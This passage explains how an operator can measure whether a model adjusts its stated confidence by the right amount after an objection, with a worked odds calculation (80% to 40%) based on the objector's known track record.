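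An operator can measure this directly using questions with known answers. The model states its confidence, receives an objection and states its confidence again. In one set of trials, the operator tells the model that a coin toss decides which answers receive an objection, so any change in confidence is an overreaction. In another, the operator tells the model the objector's true record, such as the 60% and 10% above. With that record, an objection should divide the model's odds by six, lowering its confidence from 80% to 40%. A drop to 60% is too small because it divides the odds by only 2.7, while a drop to 10% is too large because it divides them by 36.
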